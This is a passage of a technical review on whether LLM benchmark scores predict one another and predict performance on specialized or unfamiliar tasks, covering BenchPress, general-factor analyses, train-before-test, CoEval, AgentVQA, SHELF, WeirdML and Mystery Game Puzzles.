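If a few underlying quantities drive most scores, a handful of benchmarks should be enough to predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested this on a May 2026 table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in only 23.3% of the cells. Their program, BenchPress, predicts a model's score on a benchmark by taking the benchmark's average, adding how far the model usually is above or below average, and correcting the result using two factors. Using more than two factors made the predictions worse.

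When half of each model's scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. A search for the five most informative benchmarks selected GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), the Codeforces rating for competitive programming, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). Using scores on those five, BenchPress predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. With a cheaper set of five, the error was 4.55 points.

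The 3.93 figure somewhat understates the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they count the five known scores as predictions with no error. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so about a sixth of the errors are zero by definition. A stricter test predicted scores for 27 models after training BenchPress only on models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.83 with five, though this test also counts the known scores as predictions with no error.

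BenchPress put two models in the right order on a benchmark 92.1% of the time when their scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time over all pairs. About 23% of pairs were less than five points apart, and these figures suggest that BenchPress ordered only about 56% of those correctly, little better than chance. That estimate is rough because the percentages are medians across benchmarks. A model's other scores can therefore help distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but they are of little use for choosing between close rivals.

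### Why one analysis finds half and another over 90%

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two factors account for more than 90% of the variance, which seems to contradict Epoch AI's figure of about half. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) helps to explain the difference. It analyses the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of July 2026, where a single organization runs all the tests in the same way. On that leaderboard, 96 models had scores on all 12 benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The table compares the results, with the share for Zhu's first two components calculated from the variances he gives.

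| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | First component | First two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | those from 2023 or later | about 50% | not given |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | 87.0% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 7 | 10 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
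| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 | 13 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The two figures differ partly because one counts two components and the other counts one. Another reason is that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only the parts of their table with no gaps, which are small. Six models can produce at most five components, however many benchmarks there are, so the top two would hold at least 40% of the variance even if the scores were random.

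The choice of benchmarks probably matters most. The largest part of the table with no missing scores covers 13 of the 133 benchmarks, and a benchmark gets into such a part only if many developers report it. These benchmarks are likely to resemble one another. Epoch AI's analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023 and could include more unusual ones, such as video and long tasks for agents. It also filled the gaps in its table with estimates from similar models, and it is hard to guess how that affected the share.

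Nobody has run the two methods on the same table, so how much each cause contributes is unknown. Epoch AI's lower figure is probably more relevant to someone with a specialized task, because the small complete tables most often leave out specialized benchmarks.

### When the predictions fail

BenchPress's errors varied about fortyfold across models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons why some predictions were better than others. Errors were larger on benchmarks where models' scores varied widely, few models had a score, or no other benchmark was strongly correlated. They were also larger for models that don't use step-by-step reasoning, have low scores, have few known scores, or have no close match in the table. Predictions for new models were worse when BenchPress had learned only from older models.

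Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category, such as all the other mathematics tests, made no detectable difference to the prediction errors. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding that benchmarks correlate strongly across categories as well as within them. Predicting scores on one benchmark requires another that ranks models in the same way, whatever its subject.

An unusual task is likely to have no scores from other models. For example, if a company writes its own test of how well models read its insurance claims, nobody knows which public benchmark is closest to it, and the company would have to run several models on the test before it could use BenchPress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also say they haven't tested audio, robotics or scientific simulators.

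They note that a benchmark with predictable scores is still needed. Running it can show where a model fails, whether the model may have seen the questions before, and how well it performs on new kinds of data. Developers also use benchmark results to decide what to improve, so if they stopped running a benchmark because its scores were predictable, the correlation behind those predictions might not last.

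### Is one number enough?

In 2026 another group of researchers rebuilt the Epoch index to estimate four abilities per model instead of one, and included human test-takers. This was partly because most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do badly on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both people and models. The four abilities they found were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and performance on a group of older question-answering tests.

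The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one, though some of that gain probably comes from the humans in the data. Only 6% of the table had scores, which was too little data to settle what the abilities are. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting program produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists and that a new release in a model family is usually better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the humans differently. The fourth ability is also doubtful because no leading model has taken most of the tests it is based on. The results are good evidence that one number doesn't fully describe a model's abilities, but weaker evidence for these four abilities in particular.

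Zhu's results are similar for models alone. Four of his 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as writing professional documents, using a command line or serving a bank's customers. Under the rule he had fixed in advance, these four did not form a factor of their own. He then hid each of them in turn and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small gain was no larger for the four work benchmarks than for the other eight. With two other statistical methods, which fitted the data less well, the plain average predicted better than the three factors.

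So a general average accounts for most of the predictive accuracy, and a few extra factors add a little. But the other 11 benchmarks always included the remaining work benchmarks, and Zhu notes that he didn't hide all four work benchmarks together, which would have been a harder test. That test would also better match the situation of a user whose task resembles nothing on the leaderboard.

### One ability, or many skills trained at once

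Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each skill has to be developed separately, but every developer works on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players and could do nothing else, looks like a product of the contingent world. Early language models, which learned to predict text and turned out to be good at tasks that had needed specialized programs, look more like products of the deep one.

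If benchmark scores rise together because they reflect a general ability, the best model on the leaderboard should usually also be the best on tasks that no developer has worked on. If they rise together because developers train their models for many benchmarks at once, the leaderboard should be a poor guide to such tasks, since a model's rank reflects the training its developer paid for.

The formula from the discussion of panels shows why ordinary benchmarks can't settle the matter. Suppose the variance that public benchmarks share, G, is the sum of two unrelated parts, A from a common ability and P from how much work developers put into the skills those benchmarks test. Each test also has its own variance, E = 1. Only A carries over to an unusual task, so the correlation between a public benchmark and that task is A/√((A + P + E)(A + E)).

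| Ability (A) | Developers' work (P) | Correlation with another public benchmark | Correlation with an unusual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The third column is the same in every row. A researcher who looked only at public benchmarks would find an equally strong general factor in all three cases, and a program like BenchPress would make equally good predictions.

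Other evidence is only suggestive. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, but adds that such training might still generalize well.

The general factor is also related to model size and release date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor among open models appears to be largely a proxy for size. Developers seldom publish the size of leading models, so Zhu used release dates, which accounted for about half the variation in his first factor. Size fits the deep world fairly well, because a larger model trained on more text tends to improve at many tasks without separate work on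 each. Release date fits both worlds, since newer models have usually had more of everything, including work on individual tasks.

Both findings suggest that part of the general factor doesn't help in choosing between models of the same age and size. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 model settings, the size of the drop is very uncertain, and the interval around it includes zero.

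Krakauer found that on four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. If this drop is real, models are becoming more specialized and general rankings are becoming less useful. But the later group has only four models, and Krakauer considers the two-factor pattern in it unconfirmed.

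To test this directly, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark of something unusual that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. It cautions that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. It also notes that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention, so the unusual tasks people hear about are not a fair sample. The models would also need to be about the same age, since size and age alone could produce a high correlation.

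Why benchmark scores are correlated was still an open question in August 2026, when Epoch AI raised it again in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Epoch AI did mention some early signs that models' reasoning carries over to tasks they are unlikely to have trained on.

### Benchmarks and models shape each other

The comparison with human intelligence tests is imperfect because AI developers train models on the skills that benchmarks measure. Krakauer notes that benchmark designers in turn choose tasks with current models in mind, which creates a feedback loop that psychologists don't face. Developers also influence which scores are public. Most of the scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table come from the materials that developers publish with a new model, and a developer can choose which tests to include.

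*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the index depends on which tasks benchmark designers choose. A new benchmark is useful only if it separates current models, so designers look for tasks on which those models differ. If many of the new tasks are in coding, the general factor gives coding more weight, and a model that is good at coding rises on the index without improving at anything else. The essay suggests that this may explain part of the speed-up in the index in 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where those models are strongest. It estimates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones.

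The essay mainly questions the size of the gaps between models, which depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. It accepts that the order is more robust, since a model that scores higher on a benchmark is probably better at the underlying skill. Most of this criticism therefore matters less for choosing a model than for measuring the speed of progress. The exception is the index's tilt toward certain skills, which can also change the order. A legal firm that picks the top model on an index full of coding tests may get the model that is best at coding rather than at legal work.

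Epoch AI says its capability index may overestimate models trained to do well on the benchmarks themselves. It runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which limits the harm when developers publish only their best results but doesn't correct for this kind of training. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, an open model and a closed one with the same index score may not be equally good at a task that neither developer expected.

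## Language models: from general exams to specialized work

Public benchmarks predict one another fairly well, but a company's own work seldom resembles them. *The Fault in Our LLM Leaderboards* (Jandaghi and Ahrabian, 2025) compared how models rank on common leaderboards with how they rank on a varied set of other tasks. The two rankings agreed moderately at best, with correlations often below 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that about a third of model pairs swap places between the leaderboard and the task. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between public benchmarks, which means that about a quarter of pairs swap places.

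Studies that describe their models and tasks in detail make it easier to tell how much of a low correlation comes from noise or from a narrow set of models.

### Common sense on benchmarks and in other tasks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether four popular benchmarks of common sense predict results on eight other tasks that need it, including recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and judging whether a sequence of events is physically possible. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Social IQA covers people's intentions and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects.

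The panel had 23 open models from six families, released between 2022 and 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. This wide range should raise correlations. The table gives each benchmark's averages over the eight tasks, using accuracy as the score. The overlap is the number of models in both top threes divided by the number in either, so one shared model gives 0.2. The last row shows what two unrelated rankings of 23 models would give on average.

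| Benchmark | Spearman's ρ | Places moved per model | Overlap of top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA | 0.38 | 5.65 | 0.21 |
| WinoGrande | 0.34 | 5.73 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 0.34 | 5.90 | 0.10 |
| Social IQA | 0.28 | 6.28 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated orders | 0 | 7.65 | 0.08 |

With macro-F1, which weights every answer category equally, ρ was only 0.13 to 0.21 and models moved by 6.4 to 7.0 places. Usually, at most one of the top three models on a given benchmark was also in the top three for the task.

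The averages hide large differences between tasks. WinoGrande correlated at ρ = 0.88 with a test of whether models can track a character's false beliefs. Several of the benchmarks correlated negatively with a test of implicature (what a speaker implies without stating it).

Some of the disagreement must be noise. One task has only 31 questions, so the score of a model that would get half of all such questions right has a standard error of nine percentage points. Two other tasks have about 60 questions each. But noise is a poor explanation for the negative correlations on implicature, because several stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

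Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether commonsense scores improve predictions beyond what general ability provides. After they controlled for model size, model family and scores on three other tests, no correlation remained significant, although an analysis of 23 models with that many controls could easily miss a real effect. In a second analysis, they fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the sixth. On the false-belief task, size and general scores alone predicted worse than guessing the average, and adding commonsense scores raised the explained variation to 48%. On TRIP, a test of physical plausibility, adding them raised it from 4% to 45%. On the emotion and sarcasm tasks, no combination of scores predicted better than guessing the average.

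Across all the comparisons, benchmarks correlated less with tasks in their own area (social tasks for Social IQA, for example) than with other tasks. Researchers have published cleaned-up versions of all four benchmarks, but these didn't improve the predictions much. Three ranked the models much as the originals did, and the fourth, a reworded WinoGrande, had a ρ of only 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original.

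### Agents on different benchmarks

Agent rankings show a similar spread. Patel and colleagues cite Exgentic, a 2026 study in which Bandel and colleagues compared rankings on six very different agent benchmarks. The rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If these are Spearman correlations, about 18% of pairs of agents switch order between the two benchmarks with the most similar rankings, and about 40% between the two with the least similar. Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agent designs suit particular kinds of task and don't generalize robustly.

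Agent rankings hold up much better within a single benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examined how well a selection of tasks predicts results on eight agent benchmarks. The predicted rankings stayed close to the real ones even where the predicted scores were useless. On the website test Online Mind2Web, ρ was above 0.90 under one of the five test protocols, although a plain average would have been more accurate than the predicted scores. This can happen when every prediction is wrong by a similar amount in the same direction, as on the invented Task 1.

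The contrast suggests that a sample of tasks from one source can represent the rest of that source, while a different benchmark may not, even if it also tests agents. The harness may explain part of the difference in rankings between benchmarks, since Hardy and colleagues found that changing it can change how models rank on the same tasks.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Even benchmarks in the same field rank models differently. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it averaged the Kendall's τ between that benchmark's ranking and those of the others in its field. The averages ran from 0.52 for AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) to 0.79 for ARC (science questions) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). Two benchmarks in the same field therefore typically put between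 one in ten and one in four pairs of models in the opposite order.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) tested one explanation for why model rankings differ between benchmarks. Developers train their models on different mixtures of data, so one model may have been trained far more than its rivals on the kind of question a benchmark uses. Its score then reflects both how good the model is and how well its developer prepared it for that kind of question. Zhang and colleagues call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because a model can benefit even if its training data included none of the test questions.

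To address this, they gave every model the same preparation before testing it. They used 61 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families, all with fewer than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that each have at least 1,000 training examples separate from the test questions. They followed these steps for each combination of model and benchmark.

They trained the released model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples for five passes. With the same settings for every model, they used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They used separate validation questions to choose which version from the five passes to keep, then ran that version on the test questions. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models and a new ranking for each benchmark, which they compared with the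 released models' rankings.

| Rankings compared | τ, models as released | τ, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Language-understanding benchmarks with one another | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| A paraphrase test (MRPC) with all the others | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity with the benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Agreement rose for 95% of benchmark pairs, and the average share of model pairs ranked in opposite order fell from about 24% to 13%. (*One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026), a later post about the work, gives 0.52 for the models as released.) Once the models had equal preparation, agreement between fields was often nearly as high as within them.

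Perplexity, in the last row, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, the skill that its initial training targets. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, perplexity before any fine-tuning already agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.77. Much of the order among these models therefore existed before fine-tuning, rather than being created by it. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.5.

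The general factor also became stronger after fine-tuning, with the first principal component explaining 85% of the variance in scores, up from 69%. Among Qwen models alone, it explained 93%. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark results mostly reflect how much practice each model has had with each kind of task.

The 2026 conference version of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* calls the quantity that fine-tuning reveals "model potential", and recommends ordinary testing for judging models that are ready to deploy. A company that will fine-tune a model on thousands of its own examples should care about potential, and almost any of the 24 benchmarks would rank the models similarly if the company tested them after fine-tuning. A company that uses a model as it comes also gets the benefit of the developer's training. If one model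 was trained on more medical questions than another, its better score on such questions is a real advantage for a clinic, even if the comparison is unfair to the other model. The lower agreement of 0.51 is therefore the relevant figure for a company that does not fine-tune.

Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers showed the same split between networks trained with identical settings and networks as their developers released them.

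A buyer should expect less agreement after fine-tuning than the study found, for two reasons. First, the models range from GPT-2 to ones released several years later, and the first component tracks the computing power used in pretraining, both before and after fine-tuning. The potential, like the general factor, may therefore be partly a proxy for size. Second, Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. The remaining tests are mostly multiple-choice, so the results may not extend to long tasks for agents.

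The way a test presents and scores its questions can bias its results, which can make its rankings agree more or less with those of other tests. *ABCD* (2026) compares models' rankings under a standard protocol and under one that reduces these biases. With less bias, GPQA agreed more closely with easier reasoning and knowledge tests. INCLUDE, a multilingual test, agreed less with the English tests. Shared biases had created part of the apparent link between models' ability in English and in other languages, so a buyer who needs a model for another language should view a high correlation with English tests with some caution.

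### Subjects that follow the general order, and mathematics

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, studied how well a general ranking of models predicts their rankings in single subjects. They analysed 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The general ranking predicted the subject rankings well in most subjects and poorly in a few.

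Xie and colleagues estimated each model's ability in each subject, accounting for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They defined general ability as the set of model positions closest, on average, to the positions in all 56 subjects. Some subjects have fewer than 100 questions, so they also pulled each subject's estimates towards the general ones. They chose the strength of this pull by checking how well the results predicted held-back answers.

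Spearman's ρ between the subject ranking and the general ranking was above 0.98 in 40 of the 56 subjects. The table gives some examples and the subjects with the lowest values.

| Subject | ρ with the general ranking |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 1.000 |
| Marketing | 0.994 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Professional medicine | 0.988 |
| College chemistry | 0.964 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
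| Machine learning | 0.847 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

The values near 1 are partly a product of the method, which moves a subject's ranking towards the general one unless the subject's own data are strong evidence against it. The relationship is looser in the raw data, where the ordinary correlation of the models' accuracy between pairs of subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

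The same pull makes the low ρ for college mathematics, 0.442, more striking. At that value, about 35% of model pairs are in the opposite order from the general ranking. Other quantitative subjects also departed from the general order, but by less, so someone choosing a model for university mathematics can't safely rely on its general rank or even its rank in school mathematics. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because most models got most questions wrong in subjects such as high school mathematics and abstract algebra, and weak models that guess among four options end up in a random order.

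Bad questions may also play a part. On about a fifth of the questions, a model's estimated ability made no difference to its chance of answering correctly. Models averaged 17% accuracy on these, below the 25% that guessing would give, so some of the official answers may be wrong. These questions were especially common in virology, college chemistry, abstract algebra, formal logic, high school mathematics and professional law.

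The panel is very large but less varied than its size suggests. About 98% of the models are community-made variants of a few base models, and half of those with a recorded size have around 7 billion parameters. Sizes still range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, which raises the correlations. Even in this panel, forcing all the subjects to share one order moved 271 models down by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399.

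### Clinical and legal questions

In Xie and colleagues' data, model rankings in medicine and law match the general ranking about as closely as those in any other subject. College medicine had a ρ of 0.997 and international law 0.988, similar to the professional exams in the table. However, these are four-option exam questions, whereas a doctor or lawyer would mostly ask a model to work through a case.

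In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) tested models on open questions of that kind. Their software has an AI model write the questions and a marking scheme from a one-line description of a job. The candidate models answer, and three AI judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, score the answers. Because the questions are new, no candidate can have memorised them. To show why this matters, Apartsin and Aperstein trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored higher than GPT-4o mini on those questions (100% against 84.5%) but lower on fresh ones (74% against 81%).

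They then ranked six models on clinical reasoning, explaining code, legal analysis and mathematical word problems, with 25 questions for each. The table shows the ranks. The pooled ranking averages the four fields, like a small general leaderboard.

| Field | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
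| Explaining code | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Legal analysis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| All four pooled | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Three different models came first in the four fields, and the model that ranked first in the pooled results led only in legal analysis. Kendall's τ between fields averaged 0.19 (the ranks in the table give 0.22), so on average about 40% of model pairs switched order between fields. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that most practitioners would choose the wrong model if they relied on a generic leaderboard.

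Most of the disagreement comes from mathematics. Calculated from the table, τ averages 0.47 across the three comparisons without mathematics and about zero across the three that include it. Between the clinical and legal rankings, τ is 0.6, with three of the 15 model pairs reversed. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that rankings in quantitative subjects differ most from the general ranking.

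Someone who followed the pooled ranking would also have ended up only one or two places below the best model, since Gemini Flash came second in clinical reasoning and mathematics and third in code. Someone who picked GPT-4o mini because it was best at clinical questions would have had the fifth-best of the six models for mathematics.

With only six models, these correlations are very uncertain. The τ between two unrelated rankings of six models has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so an average of 0.19 is hard to distinguish from either no agreement or a fair amount. The clinical results also varied between tests. In an earlier test of three models on 40 clinical questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.873) and GPT-4o mini (0.864) nearly tied. On the 25 questions behind the table, GPT-4o mini came first and GPT-3.5 Turbo came last. Some of the apparent differences between fields could therefore be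 differences between small sets of questions.

The AI judges are another reason for doubt. On science questions with a single correct answer, their scores had a correlation of 0.86 with whether the answer was correct. On summaries, their scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text. Clinical and legal cases are more like summaries than like questions with a single correct answer. The study has 1,800 scores for 100 questions, six models and three judges, so each judge must have scored every model, including its own company's. Models from the judges' three companies took the first three places in the pooled ranking, though OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked lower. In a separate check, Apartsin and Aperstein found that judges' bias was small, with some favoring their own company's models and others marking them down, so it may not have changed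 the order.

In medicine and law, exam results from thousands of models agree closely with the general ranking, but the method itself strengthens that agreement. The results on open cases come from six models and a few dozen questions, and they don't rule out a specialized ranking that differs considerably from the general one.

### Tests that resemble the work

If general scores don't always predict performance on specialized work, a test closer to the user's work might do better. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) offers a direct comparison for models that take in images and act on them. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from 23 datasets, 200 in each of five areas. A question might show a web page, a video or a robot's view and ask what to do next or where something is.

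Gupta and colleagues compared the AgentVQA ranking of some of the 22 models they tested with rankings on three general tests. Spearman's ρ was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (university-level questions about images), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQAPro (questions about charts). Gemini 3.1 Pro was second on both AgentVQA and MMMU-Pro but fifth on GPQA Diamond. They used only 150 to 250 questions from each general test, so noise accounts for some of the disagreement.

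SpatialWorld is a benchmark in which agents move and act inside simulated environments. Across the 12 models scored on both benchmarks, rankings on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions correlated at ρ = 0.895 with rankings on the part of SpatialWorld set in physical surroundings. The other areas of AgentVQA agreed less with SpatialWorld. AgentVQA uses written questions about images and videos, while SpatialWorld uses live simulation. The spatial planning questions and SpatialWorld both depend on understanding space, which seems to have mattered more than the difference in format.

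The two correlations aren't fully comparable, because the 12 models are not the same set that Gupta and colleagues used for the general tests. A wider spread of ability among the 12 would by itself raise the correlation. With 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.895 runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.97, so the difference from the 0.67 for MMMU-Pro is only suggestive.

Averaging over the five areas gives a small general leaderboard, but it hides large differences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

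| Model | Average | Web pages | First-person video | Games | Spatial planning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.5 | 40.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 55.0 | 47.0 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 51.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 55.0 | 43.0 | 72.5 | 61.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.4 | 38.0 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 38.2 | 16.0 | 59.0 | 44.5 | 41.0 | 30.5 |

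Claude Sonnet 5 ranked fourteenth of 22 on average but fourth on web pages. Someone choosing a model for a tool that operates websites would have dismissed it based on the average alone. With 200 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about three and a half points, so fourth place could easily have been eighth. The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show that the reasoning setting can matter more than the choice of model. Turning reasoning off lowered its score by 31 points on web pages and 10 on first-person video.

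Sorting a library's collection with software is an even more specialized task. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can group and search documents by meaning. MTEB, the best-known general leaderboard for such models, draws on a collection of 1,451 tasks, none of which involves library cataloguing. Bommarito used AI models to write 62,899 documents, each with an assigned subject, genre and readership from the Library of Congress's categories.

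He then ranked 24 embedding models by how well they sorted documents into 21 subjects, and did the same with two collections of real texts. One has passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and the other, LCSHBench, has university catalogue records.

| Collections compared | Spearman's ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Project Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
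| Project Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The models' ranking carried over well between collections with very different texts, but their scores did not. A simple word-counting method trained on SHELF scored 0.88 on other SHELF documents but 0.32 on the Gutenberg passages. The ranking also held when Bommarito changed the subject task to searching, grouping or matching documents, with ρ between 0.81 and 0.95 against the real collections. When he removed the three weakest models, the lowest correlation fell to 0.655, still clearly positive.

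SHELF also shows that a small panel of models can be misleading. Sorting documents into 133 genre categories was far harder than sorting them by subject, with the best score dropping from 0.89 to 0.26. After nine small models had finished both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.45, which would have suggested that the tasks need different models, but it was 0.815 with all 24 models.

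Even when a benchmark and a task are in the same field, they can rank models differently. Qwen3-Embedding was second of 25 configurations at sorting by subject but ninth at sorting by genre. RoBERTa, an older model, was last on both tasks but first at finding documents in the same broad genre category. BM25, a standard keyword method that uses no neural network, was among the last three on every search task. Another word-counting method was third at sorting by subject and first at judging how formal a text is.

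Bommarito didn't compare his rankings with MTEB's, so SHELF can't show how useful the general leaderboard would have been to a library. His models are small, with at most 596 million parameters, while the leaders on general embedding leaderboards have billions. He cites FinMTEB, a benchmark of embedding models for finance, which found that a model's general rank was not a reliable guide to its rank on financial tasks. On one of those tasks, judging whether two financial texts mean the same thing, a simple count of words beat every neural model.

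## Unusual tasks that developers have not trained for

Sorting a library's texts by subject is specialized, but it is still an ordinary task for a language model. Some users have tasks unlike anything in a model's training. A leaderboard should predict rankings on those tasks well if benchmark scores rise together because of one general ability, but poorly if developers trained each skill separately.

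### How test makers look for unfamiliar tasks

Outsiders can't see most training data. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the limits of that data have become harder to understand as companies have spent billions of dollars on it. A task that appears nowhere on the public web could still resemble thousands of examples that a company bought privately.

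Test makers can only make it unlikely that models have seen a task before. The table shows how four tests try to do this and what may still be familiar to the models.

| Test | What is new or hidden | What may be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | Most of the tasks, known only by name | Writing machine-learning code |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | The game and all the positions | The well-known game behind the variant |
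| EBR-bench | The strategy of a board game few people play | Card games in general |
| ForecastBench-Sim | Each simulated city, war and epidemic | The simulation programs |

### Small machine-learning problems

*WeirdML* has a language model build a much smaller model for each of 17 unusual datasets. The language model is given a description of the problem and some sample code, then writes a program in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The program has two minutes to run on one graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The language model then receives the program's output and test-set accuracy, and can revise the program up to four times.

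The website describes six of the tasks. In one, each example is a set of 512 points, some of which trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star while the rest are noise. Language models have basically solved the version where the shapes stay in one place. When the shapes move, turn and change size, most models do little better than guessing, although the best score is almost 90%. Another task is to recognise digits using only 26 labelled examples and almost 16,000 unlabelled ones.

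A run's score is the best test accuracy among its five submissions. A model's score on a task is its average over runs (at least five for most models), and its overall score is the average over the 17 tasks. Taking the best of five submissions inflates every model's score a little, and probably inflates it most for models whose accuracy varies widely between submissions.

WeirdML is a weak test of whether general rankings predict rankings on unusual tasks, because Epoch AI's capability index includes it. A fair comparison would require recomputing the index without WeirdML. The hidden tasks are more useful for checking whether some developers' models do worse on tests the developers can't see.

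### A secret game

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch AI won't name. A program played random games to the middle and kept positions with a single best move. The model reads each position as text and submits one move, which counts only if it is the best one. Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt, any example positions or the models' transcripts, so that developers can't easily prepare for the test.

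In August 2026, Epoch AI reported that models had improved on these puzzles even though developers seemed unlikely to have trained on the game. Its second example was MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild large software packages from scratch. Models do nearly as well on it in programming languages with little training data as in common ones. Both results suggest that at least some of what models learn carries over to unfamiliar material, and that a much newer model is a reasonable choice for an unfamiliar puzzle.

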